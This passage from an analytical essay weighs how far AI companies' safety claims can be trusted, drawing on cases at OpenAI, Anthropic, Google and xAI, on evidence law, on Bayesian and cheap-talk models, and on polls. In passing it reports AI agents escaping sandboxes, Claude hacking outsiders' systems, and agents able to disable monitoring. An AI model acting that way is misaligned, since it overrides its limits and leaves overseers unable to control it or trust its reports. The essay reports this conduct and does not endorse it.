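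Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the rule's meaning before releasing the model, a point that holds even if the wording was unclear. A company that writes a rule, finds it ambiguous when it becomes inconvenient, and then chooses the reading that permits the release gives outsiders little reason to rely on its other rules. However, OpenAI didn't conceal its interpretation but published it alongside the model, where critics could find it and object.

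"Ambiguity" is therefore the fairest label for the public record, and it is a flaw in a document meant to set out in advance what the company will do. If Calvin is right about the wording, OpenAI broke a commitment. The charge is still a watchdog's accusation rather than a legal finding, and the attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

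### Murati's account of the skipped review

The accusation that comes closest to alleging an outright lie is from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who gave sworn testimony by video in Musk's suit against the company in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviews models before release, and that the lawyers had not. She answered "no" when asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, and "not always" when asked whether she saw him as candid with her by the fall of 2023.

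Sworn testimony from a senior insider is better evidence than an anonymous remark in a news story, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. But this is still one person's account, and Murati has reasons to think badly of Altman. She now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and she testified that he had undermined her at OpenAI. Altman may also have misunderstood what a lawyer said, in which case his statement was false but not a lie.

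OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and took him back within days. The closest thing to an official answer came in March 2024, two years before the testimony, when OpenAI announced that WilmerHale, a law firm it had hired, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions but kept the full report private. Neither the summary nor the verdict in Musk's suit settles whether Altman misreported to Murati what the lawyers had advised, since the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late.

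If her account is right and Altman knew the truth, this was a lie, and the only one among these cases that an identified witness has described under oath. It was not a safety claim to the public, but OpenAI does ask the public to trust its internal reviews. For example, it defended GPT-5.3-Codex by saying that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process". Such an assurance is worth less if the chief executive can get a model out of review by misreporting what the lawyers said.

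### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic released its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

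Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause, as GovAI explains, was that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does, while the promise bound only Anthropic. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer stopped and the rest went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark PC Gamer repeats in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

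The argument is serious, and keeping the old rule for appearance's sake would be foolish for a company that believed it. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had competitors and no guarantee that they would stop if it did. The promise was valuable to outsiders mainly because it seemed to apply even when stopping would hurt the company, and a promise to pause only when rivals also pause is much easier to keep.

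Anthropic's defenders answer that the old policy promised less than people thought. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and pushed for the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He grants that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making commitments it could not later abandon.

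Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over how reasonable that impression had been. One quoted an earlier essay on such commitments, which described developers as promising to delay a model "if needed" until the safeguards were ready. The reader thought it would be odd if that promise carried the unstated condition "unless other groups are not also delaying". The reader also pointed to a later passage in the essay acknowledging that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

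The removal was a change of policy that Anthropic announced, and critics object to losing the promise, not to the release of a particular model that the old rule should have stopped. It is harder to tell whether the company misled anyone before February. If it knew that employees, customers or legislators thought the promise was firmer than it was, and didn't correct them because their belief was useful, that was an omission. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far the company broke promises or benefited from people's belief in them, and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky's explanation is therefore poor evidence of what the people who wrote those commitments meant.

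### The "not a safe AI company" statement

The dropped promise came up again on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, researchers who want AI development to slow down, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up.

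The coalition accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. Only some of these charges are about honesty.

Anthropic would admit to much of the first accusation, since it does warn about the danger and does want to be at the front. A company that races toward something it calls dangerous may be reckless or mistaken, but its warning could still be true. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A company could face that accusation even if it were completely candid.

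The charge that Anthropic quietly weakened its pledges is easier to check, and it is partly right. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but it announced the change on its own website the day it took effect (Anthropic, 2026). The announcement does open by presenting the change favorably, as reinforcing what had worked and improving the policy where necessary. The evidence on lobbying is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from the company as stronger than a rival proposal in some ways, weaker in others, and likely to override much state law. Amodei replies that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

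The headline charge cannot be proved or disproved, because there is no agreed definition of a "safe AI company". If Anthropic had used the phrase in an advertisement, a court would probably have called it puffery, and the accusation is equally vague. Some of the accusers also have connections to a competitor. Igor Babuschkin, who signed, co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has worked as a safety adviser to xAI. These connections do not make them wrong, but their claims warrant the same caution as Anthropic's.

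An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Amodei had given a fuller answer in October, when Calvin, who also disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework, made similar charges. Amodei said removing the pause commitments was necessary for flexibility, and argued that Anthropic had taken many steps that helped safety and cost it money. He agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes.

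One of those examples is a better candidate for a false assurance than anything the coalition lists. Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked into outsiders' systems, and blamed a misconfigured test rather than "misaligned goals" in the model. The company later walked the letter back, and Amodei conceded, in Mowshowitz's summary, that it could have handled the matter better. Nobody has shown that Anthropic disbelieved what it wrote, so "lie" would be too strong. But it gave legislators the most reassuring explanation with more confidence than it could later defend.

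In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who signed the statement, makes a related complaint about Amodei's public remarks. He describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked whether Amodei earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about the company. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. Amodei may have misunderstood Coxon, but he misdescribed criticism of his own company in a way that favored it.

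Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf argues that Anthropic always paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to the harm its chatbot could do now. On this view, the company dropped only a "veneer of safety" in February. The disagreement is about what safety means, so better evidence about Anthropic's honesty would not resolve it.

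### Late reports from Google and xAI

Google's best-documented lapse was publishing a safety report late. In July 2023, it promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, including the safety tests it had run. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without such a report. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short report in mid-April, but several outside experts complained that the report was too thin for them to learn much about the risks.

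That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the similar promises it had made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was honoring its public commitments. The report appeared about three weeks late, which can fairly be called a broken commitment, though a small one. The label "experimental" is a weak excuse when the public can already use the model, because a safety report is most useful before people start to rely on the product. But the critics did not show that anything in the report was false, and no law at the time required Google to publish it.

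xAI made a more precise promise and broke it more plainly. At the Seoul summit it agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It produced a draft that month, which covered only future models, and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The deadline passed in May with nothing published, as the Midas Project pointed out. In July xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Hendrycks, as its adviser, said publicly that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but outsiders had no results to examine. The revised framework and a report on Grok 4 both came out in August.

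This is the clearest broken commitment of all the cases, largely because xAI's promise included a date. It does not show that xAI is less trustworthy than a company that promised only to act "responsibly", because nobody can tell whether that company has broken its promise.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Individual cases come to light because a journalist or a watchdog went looking, so they may not be typical. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead assessed how much public evidence each of the 16 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and 2024 had given that it was keeping them. The signatories include Google but not xAI.

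The companies had made eight commitments, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on safety. Many were too vague to score as written, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 narrower indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. They searched for what each company had published up to the end of 2024, and gave one point for an indicator if the documents showed that the company had met it and zero if not.

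The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple signed only in July 2024 and had less than six months to build a record. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

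A score of zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so these figures do not show that the companies broke about half their promises. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had promised to do certain things, not to publish proof of them. A company that strictly restricted access to its model weights might say nothing about it, because describing its defenses could help a thief, and would still score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some commitments made little sense for some signatories, such as companies that largely do not develop their own models.

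A high score, by contrast, may overstate how well a company kept its promises. The researchers deliberately used only what the companies had disclosed and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score. OpenAI's 83% therefore means that it published the most complete account of keeping its promises. A score built from a company's own documents could not establish whether that account was accurate, and California now disputes the accuracy of some of OpenAI's later claims.

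Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify in advance what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that the public be able to verify that evidence. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex might have been much shorter if OpenAI's framework had met that standard by specifying whether the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy and which test result would count as showing it.

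## Whether past deception is a reason to disbelieve a safety claim

Until outsiders can verify safety claims for themselves, they have to decide how much a company's word is worth, and a record of deception seems an obvious reason to trust it less. The reasoning behind that reaction has several steps:

1. The company deceived people in the past.
2. The deception shows a lasting disposition to deceive.
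3. That disposition extends to what the company says about safety.
4. The safety claim rests on the company's word.
5. So the claim deserves less belief than it would if the company had a clean record.

The safety claim could still be true even if the conclusion is correct. Each premise can also hold to a greater or lesser degree, so an objection to one may weaken the reason to doubt the claim without removing it.

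Philosophers disagree about when people may believe what others tell them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists think a listener first needs independent reasons to consider the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists think a listener may believe a speaker unless there is a reason not to. They would disagree about whether to believe a new AI developer with no record. But both think a listener should stop believing a claim when there is an unanswered reason to think it false or unlikely to be true. Whether an old fraud is such a reason depends on the premises above.

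### Accusations that may be untrue

Some of the alleged deception may never have happened. No court has ruled on California's complaint against OpenAI, Nate's founder has pleaded not guilty, and several companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. A defender of these companies could argue that unproved accusations should not count against them, since a jury must presume a defendant innocent.

But the presumption of innocence exists to keep the state from punishing innocent people, and a hospital isn't punishing a company when it hesitates to buy its model. The hospital only needs to estimate how likely an accusation is to be true. If it thinks the chance is even, it should lose some confidence in the company, though less than if the accusation were proved.

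An assessment of past deception should also avoid counting one accusation several times. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, who study how people revise their beliefs about a source, distinguish independent sources from those that share a background. Ten news stories that summarize California's complaint all depend on it, so together they are hardly better evidence than the complaint alone.

### Whether a company stays dishonest

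The people at a company who deceived someone may have left, or may work in a different department from those who make its safety claims. A sales director who exaggerated what a chatbot could do may never have met the researchers who write its system card.

Psychologists disagree about how well even one person's past behavior predicts what they will do. Some argue that circumstances matter much more than character. Observer's *Not So Situational*, a letter from psychologists who reject that view, cites a summary of more than 25,000 studies in which personality and situation contributed almost equally to various outcomes. Those studies concern individuals, but if situations matter that much, a company's defense that the people responsible have left is weaker than it seems. A company that misled investors because it was short of money and expected nobody to check may still be short of money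 after the responsible executives leave, and their replacements would then face the same temptation.

A company can't defend itself by pointing to staff turnover if its leaders are the same. Amodei, whose remark about the "slog" of acquiring books legally appears in the piracy ruling, still runs Anthropic. A company has a better defense if it dismissed the people responsible and changed who approves its public statements, preferably in a way outsiders can confirm.

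The point about separate departments is stronger for a technical report than for a press release. Researchers who put their names to a test result risk their own reputations, and they may not care much about the share price. But executives usually decide what the company publishes, and outsiders rarely learn what they cut. If Murati's account of the skipped review is accurate, a chief executive can also interfere with the safety process.

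### Whether dishonesty about money extends to safety

People can be honest about one subject and dishonest about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of friends who speak reliably about their own taste in music but much less reliably about politics. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* describes a form of argument that applies only within a single subject. If most of what a person says about a subject is true, then another claim they make about that subject is probably true. By this reasoning, GenesisAI's baseless revenue forecasts are a reason to doubt its next forecast, but little reason to doubt its claims about other subjects.

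Whether past deception is a reason to disbelieve a safety claim depends less on its subject than on whether the company had a similar motive and a similar chance of getting away with it. Evolv allegedly helped to remove bad results from a test report and then called the report independent. A developer could do the same with a system card, for the same commercial reasons, and its readers would be no more likely to notice. Meta's leaderboard score is also a fairly close match, because a developer could just as easily publish safety results from one version of a model and release another. Anthropic's copying of books is a weaker match, because it did not depend on a lie.

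The law professor H. Richard Uviller argued in *Unconvinced, Unreconstructed, and Unrepentant* (1994) that witnesses decide whether to lie mainly by considering what they stand to gain and whether the lie will persuade. He doubted that their earlier crimes matter much by comparison. If he is right, readers should worry less about an AI company's history and more about what it stands to lose by telling the truth now.

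Even a company with a clean record has a strong motive to call a dangerous, expensive model safe. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows that someone can benefit from building a reputation through reliable behavior and later exploiting it. Years of accuracy about small matters are therefore limited evidence of what a company will say when billions of dollars depend on the answer.

High stakes can also make a company more honest. A company that exaggerates its sales might still refuse to lie about whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, if only because being exposed after a disaster would ruin the company. This objection is most persuasive for dangers that would soon become public, and weaker for claims about internal monitoring, which could be false for years without visible harm.

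### Arguments, testimony and ad hominem attacks

The Fallacy Files, a website about errors in reasoning, suggests asking whether a person under attack is arguing or testifying. Listeners can judge an argument by its reasons, whoever gives them. But a person who testifies asks to be believed, so listeners need to know whether that person is believable. A company's past deception is therefore relevant when the company asks to be believed about safety, though its defender might dismiss the evidence as an ad hominem, an attack on the speaker that leaves the claim unanswered.

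Anthropic has offered both arguments and testimony. It argued that a careful developer should not promise to stop alone, because less careful ones would then determine the pace of development. The pirated books have no bearing on whether that argument is sound. But the company's statement that no safety or security incident had prompted its training delay was testimony, so its record is relevant to whether that statement should be believed.

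In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the philosopher David Hitchcock argues that people who attack a speaker's motives seldom make the mistake that textbooks accuse them of. He accepts that it would be a mistake to treat bias as proof that someone is wrong. But he describes a government scientist who told an audience that people with much to lose were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. When Hitchcock asked what this was meant to show, the scientist agreed that it was a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully. A companion paper, *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, adds that casting doubt on a statement that rests only on the speaker's word is not a reply to an argument.

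Published data may or may not require readers to trust the company that published it. After LMArena tested the downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick, nobody needed to trust Meta about how that version ranked. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model that the company has not released, so they must trust that the company ran it as described and reported all the results. A mathematical proof needs no such trust, because a reader can check every step. More generally, *The Social Epistemology of Argument* states that a speaker's credibility matters when listeners depend on the speaker's testimony to decide whether to accept a premise.

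Doubting testimony because the speaker has deceived people before is therefore not an ad hominem fallacy, and most of what companies say about their unreleased models is testimony. Rejecting a proof or a repeatable test because of who published it is still a fallacy.

### How courts treat a witness who has lied

American courts have long had to decide when a person's past may count against their word. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in federal courts, generally forbids using past wrongs to show that someone has a bad character and therefore acted badly on a particular occasion (reproduced in Indiana University's *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts*). For example, a prosecutor may not use a defendant's earlier bank robberies to argue that he is the kind of person who robs banks and therefore committed the robbery he is on trial for.

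The usual justification for excluding character evidence, according to *Character Evidence as a Conduit for Implicit Bias*, is that jurors give it too much weight or punish the defendant for past conduct. Cardiff University's *Legal Character Evidence Prohibitions and the Opacity of Character* likewise argues that character evidence is less reliable than people commonly think. Both points are reasons for caution about concluding from a scandal at an AI company alone that its models are unsafe.

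But the prohibition has an exception for witnesses, which appears in the text of Rule 404 published by GovInfo (2015). A witness asks the jury for belief, and the rules let the other side give reasons to withhold it:

- Under Rule 608, as the Eleventh Circuit's *Annotations and Comments* quotes it, other people may testify that a witness is untruthful or has a reputation for being so.
- The same rule, in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, lets a judge allow questions about specific acts that bear on the witness's truthfulness. If the witness denies them, the lawyer generally may not bring in outside evidence to prove them for that purpose.
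- Rule 609, also available from Indiana University, requires the judge to admit a conviction for any crime that involved a dishonest act or false statement as one of its elements. Stricter conditions apply once ten years have passed since the conviction or the end of the prison term, whichever is later.

*The Liar's Mark* describes the requirement to admit convictions for crimes of dishonesty as the only federal evidence rule that does not let judges exclude evidence as too prejudicial. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended making it harder to use convictions for other crimes against defendants who testify, but left the provision on dishonesty unchanged.

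These rules would treat the accusations against AI companies very differently from one another. If Kubient's former chief executive testified, the jury would almost certainly hear about his fraud conviction. A lawyer might be allowed to ask an Evolv executive about the edited test report, but would have to accept the answer. A judge would have to decide whether downloading pirated books bears on truthfulness before letting a lawyer ask one of Anthropic's founders about it.

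Rule 404 also permits evidence of past acts for purposes other than proving character, such as showing what someone knew or that they did not make a mistake. California could try to use earlier escapes by OpenAI's agents to show that the company knew its sandboxes were not secure. That argument is stronger than an appeal to the company's general reputation because it does not assume that the company tends to be dishonest.

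The comparison with courts has limits. Evidence rules protect jurors, who must decide quickly and cannot investigate for themselves, while a regulator can take months and request documents. However, jurors can watch a witness being cross-examined, which is not possible with a system card.

### A numerical example

Probability theory offers a way to estimate how much belief a claim should lose. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, use to study how people should treat reports from sources that may be unreliable. For a company's claim, the rule says:

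P(true | asserted) = P(asserted | true) × P(true) / [P(asserted | true) × P(true) + P(asserted | false) × P(false)]

P(true) is the probability a reader assigns to the claim before the company says anything. P(asserted | true) and P(asserted | false) are the probabilities that the company would make the claim if it were true and if it were false, respectively.

Suppose a company says that it monitors all its internal AI agents. A reader already thought this 80% likely, and believes the company would be 90% likely to say so if it were true and 20% likely if it were false. The probability that the company monitors all its agents and says so is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the probability that it doesn't but says so anyway is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The reader's belief should rise to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.04), or about 95%.

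The table shows what happens if the reader then learns of misconduct. The figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones for any company.

| What the reader thinks of the company | Belief before the claim | Chance of the claim if true | Chance of the claim if false | Belief after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Even chance that an accusation of deception is true | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
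| Deceptive | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| Would say the same either way | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Deceptive and careless | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.66 |

The ratio of the two chances, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the company's word counts as evidence. It is 4.5 for the mostly honest company, about 1.3 for the deceptive one, and exactly 1 for the company that would say the same thing either way. A drop in belief from 0.95 to 0.84 triples the estimated chance that the monitoring is incomplete, from about 5% to 16%. An insurer or a regulator might accept a 5% risk but not a 16% one.

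A worthless assurance leaves belief unchanged at 0.80 and is not evidence of danger. The company's statement would lower belief only if the company were more likely to claim complete monitoring when it didn't have it than when it did. Merdes and colleagues make the same distinction between a source whose reports are unrelated to the truth and a systematic liar, whose reports are evidence against what they claim. Few companies could be systematic liars about safety, because a company with a safe product has good reason to say so.

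Belief falls below its starting point only in the last row, and the assurance does not cause the drop. The reader there has taken the misconduct as a sign that the company cuts corners generally, and so thinks complete monitoring less likely even before considering the assurance. That inference is reasonable if the misconduct was sloppy, as GenesisAI's forecasts were according to the SEC, but odd if it was a carefully planned fraud, which may show considerable skill.

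The example also shows that misconduct should not surprise a cynic who always assumed the company would call itself safe whatever the facts, since the cynic already gave its word no weight. Uviller's opponent, Richard Friedman, argued similarly that a guilty defendant who testifies will almost certainly deny the crime, whether or not they have lied before, so the jury learns little from their record about whether they would lie if guilty. Uviller replied that the record, if it shows anything, shows that the defendant is guilty. In the AI case, that would be the last row of the table, where the misconduct changes what the reader thinks the company does as well as what it would say.

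Readers also judge a source by what it says. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, studied how judgments of a source and its message affect each other. One risk is that someone who already thinks AI is safe may come to trust a company simply for agreeing with them. In one model that Merdes and colleagues examine, a source is either perfectly reliable or makes a claim with a fixed probability, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a reader thinks these two possibilities are equally likely and hears a claim they already thought 80% likely. If an unreliable source would make that claim half the time, trust in the source should rise from 50% to 62%. If it would make the claim 95% of the time, trust should fall to 46%. Calling a product safe therefore shouldn't raise trust in a company that would do so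 in almost any circumstances.

### Cheap talk

Economists study the same problem by asking when a speaker has a reason to tell the truth. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel 2007) describes a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message and the receiver acts on it. Both care about the facts and about what the receiver does. Economists call the message cheap because sending it, even if it is false, does not in itself make the sender worse off.

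*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such messages can still convey rough information. The sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that an AI model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that a regulator decides how freely the company may release it, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator wants the two numbers to match, but the company always wants 0.1 more freedom. If the regulator believed exact safety reports, the company would add 0.1 to each one, so the regulator would soon stop believing them.

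But the company can credibly report whether the number is above or below 0.3. The regulator then grants freedom equal to the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for a low report and 0.65 for a high one. A company whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like a freedom of 0.4, which is equally far from both. It does better with the low report if its model is less safe than that, and with the high report if it is safer, so it never gains by lying. If the company wanted at least 0.25 more freedom than the regulator wanted to give, it could not credibly report anything.

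The bad news in this example is more informative than the good news, because "below 0.3" leaves less than a third of the scale, while "above 0.3" leaves more than two-thirds. Regulators should expect this pattern whenever companies want more freedom than the public would choose to give them.

Past deception can suggest that a company's interests are further from the public's than people thought, or that the company does not mind lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a sender who is worse off the bigger the lie, which might be because of conscience, fear of exposure or legal penalties. Without any such deterrent, the sender's messages are cheap talk, but a strong deterrent can make them more informative. A company that lied readily to investors has given some evidence that conscience, at least, does little to deter it.

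### Admissions against interest

An admission against interest is a statement that harms the person who makes it. It is still fairly credible when it comes from a known liar, because someone lying for their own benefit would say something else. According to California, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even a reader who thinks OpenAI habitually deceives the public has little reason to think it inflated that number and should, if anything, suspect that the true number is higher.

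An admission is weaker evidence of candor when the company had little choice. OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face contacted the company, when the story was likely to come out anyway. The announcement is good evidence that the attack happened, but little evidence of what OpenAI would disclose if nobody else knew.

AI companies' warnings about their own technology seem to go against their interests, since they could frighten customers and invite regulation, but critics see them as marketing. The two views lead to very different estimates of how likely a warning is to be true. Suppose a reader thinks it 20% likely that a new model can attack well-defended computer systems, and the company warns that it can. If the company would give this warning 50% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the reader's belief should rise to 71%. If the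 company would give it 40% of the time even when it is false, because it is good publicity, the reader's belief should rise only to 24%.

The companies could also be admitting to some dangers to make their other statements more believable. Similarly, Kartik and Van Weelden (2014) argue in *Cheap Talk in Elections* that politicians sometimes admit to unpopular views because voters may prefer a candidate whose faults they know to one who might be hiding something and may pander once in office.

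Which view is right depends on the warning. A warning that a model is extremely capable is partly a boast, and the AI-washing cases show that companies lie about capability to impress investors. OpenAI's early notice that Astra might reach its "Critical" level for cyberattacks is this kind of warning, although it also had a downside for the company, whose own rules attach consequences to that level. OpenAI's October report on agents that could disable monitoring, which California now cites against the company, had little obvious value as advertising and is closer to an admission.

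Amodei's broad warnings about the pace of AI are harder to classify. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when he made some of them, so they may have helped the company. But much of what he says is argument, which readers can judge without deciding whether he is sincere.

What the company lied about also matters. If it was caught exaggerating what its AI can do, its warnings are less credible, because they are also claims about what its AI can do. If it was caught hiding failures, its assurances are less credible, but its warnings may be more so, since a company that plays down its problems has probably not exaggerated the ones it admits.

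### From one company to another

Some people trust all AI companies less after learning that one committed fraud. Deception at one company is a reason to trust another less if the same cause could be at work in both, such as pressure from investors or a race to release models first.

Suppose a reader doesn't know whether the market pressure on developers to exaggerate their safety work is strong or weak. If it is strong, 60% of them exaggerate, and if it is weak, 20% do. The reader thinks each equally likely, so puts the chance that any particular developer exaggerates at 40%. After learning that one developer did, the reader should raise the probability of strong pressure to 75% and the estimate for the next developer to 50%. But a reader who already knew how strong the pressure was would learn nothing about the second developer from the first, unless the two were linked in some other way.

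The AI-washing cases are weak evidence about frontier developers. Delphia and OpenAI are both called "AI companies", but the label covers businesses with different products, investors and chances of getting caught. That Delphia, an investment adviser, falsely claimed to have an algorithm is no reason to trust OpenAI less. People also already knew that some companies lie to investors, and journalists and regulators look for the ones that do, so another example barely changes anyone's estimate of how common such lies are.

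After the late safety reports from Google and xAI, a reader could reasonably become a little more doubtful of any developer's promise to publish a safety report on time, while giving more weight to that developer's own record. Competing developers face the same temptation to release first and document later, whatever their character.

Similarly, if OpenAI is right that every major AI lab has the same trouble with containment, the leaks in its sandboxes are a reason to doubt that other developers' sandboxes hold, but not a reason to think those developers lied about them.

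## What polls and experiments show about lost trust

How much less people should believe a company's safety claims after misconduct depends on what the company did and why. Polls and experiments can show how people actually respond. Pollsters have measured how many people distrust AI companies but rarely ask why. Experimenters have shown that some kinds of misconduct reduce trust, but they mostly studied job applicants, carmakers and chatbots rather than AI companies' safety claims.

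### How much people trust AI companies

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That includes the 45% of all respondents who chose "none at all". Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the margin of error as 3.5 percentage points.

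In the same poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. At least 12% of respondents backed the standards without saying that they distrusted the leaders, so distrust cannot fully explain the support. People may want independent checks even on leaders they trust.

Other pollsters asked different questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) report Pew Research Center surveys. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents data from the polling firm Morning Consult. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a poll of young adults for CNBC.

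| Source | Respondents, 2026 | Subject of the question | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none | 59% in 2024 |
| Laughlin | 1,048 US adults, May | Trust in AI in general | 63% had only a little or none | 56% in August 2025 |
| Park | US adults, June | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | 52% were more concerned than excited | 50% in 2025, 37% in 2021 |
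| Wilkins | More than 1,000 US adults aged 18 to 34, August | Trust in nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI | 69% did not trust Altman | None given |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,202 US adults, September | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% had little or none | None given |

The table's distrust figures for February (59%) and September (74%) don't show that distrust of AI companies rose, because Pew asked about the companies and Quinnipiac asked about their leaders. Pew also let people answer "not sure", which 6% did.

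Polls that ask about brands get much more favorable answers. In April 2026, Morning Consult asked Americans whether they trusted ten leading AI brands to do the right thing. On average, the share who trusted a brand exceeded the share who distrusted it by 8.5 points. Many people apparently think better of Gemini or Copilot than of the executives who sell them, or have never connected the two.

People still distrust AI brands more than brands in most other industries. Laughlin ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of 198 categories, counting only people who know the brands. About 26% of those people distrust the average AI brand, compared with 32% for tobacco.

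Opinion is also unfavorable in Britain, where three in five people are not fans of the big AI companies (Hale 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). But tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular there, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

### Few pollsters ask about safety claims

People who tell a pollster they have no trust in AI leaders may think the leaders lie about safety tests, but they may equally dislike Musk's politics or think the leaders are greedy. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question for Americans dated November 13, doesn't separate these reasons either, as the words "in general" make explicit.

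Morning Consult came closest to asking whether people believe AI companies' safety claims. In May it showed people a list of statements about American AI companies and asked which they agreed with. Only 13% agreed that the companies are "upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products", and the same share agreed that they are sincerely interested in limiting harm. A third agreed that the companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks".

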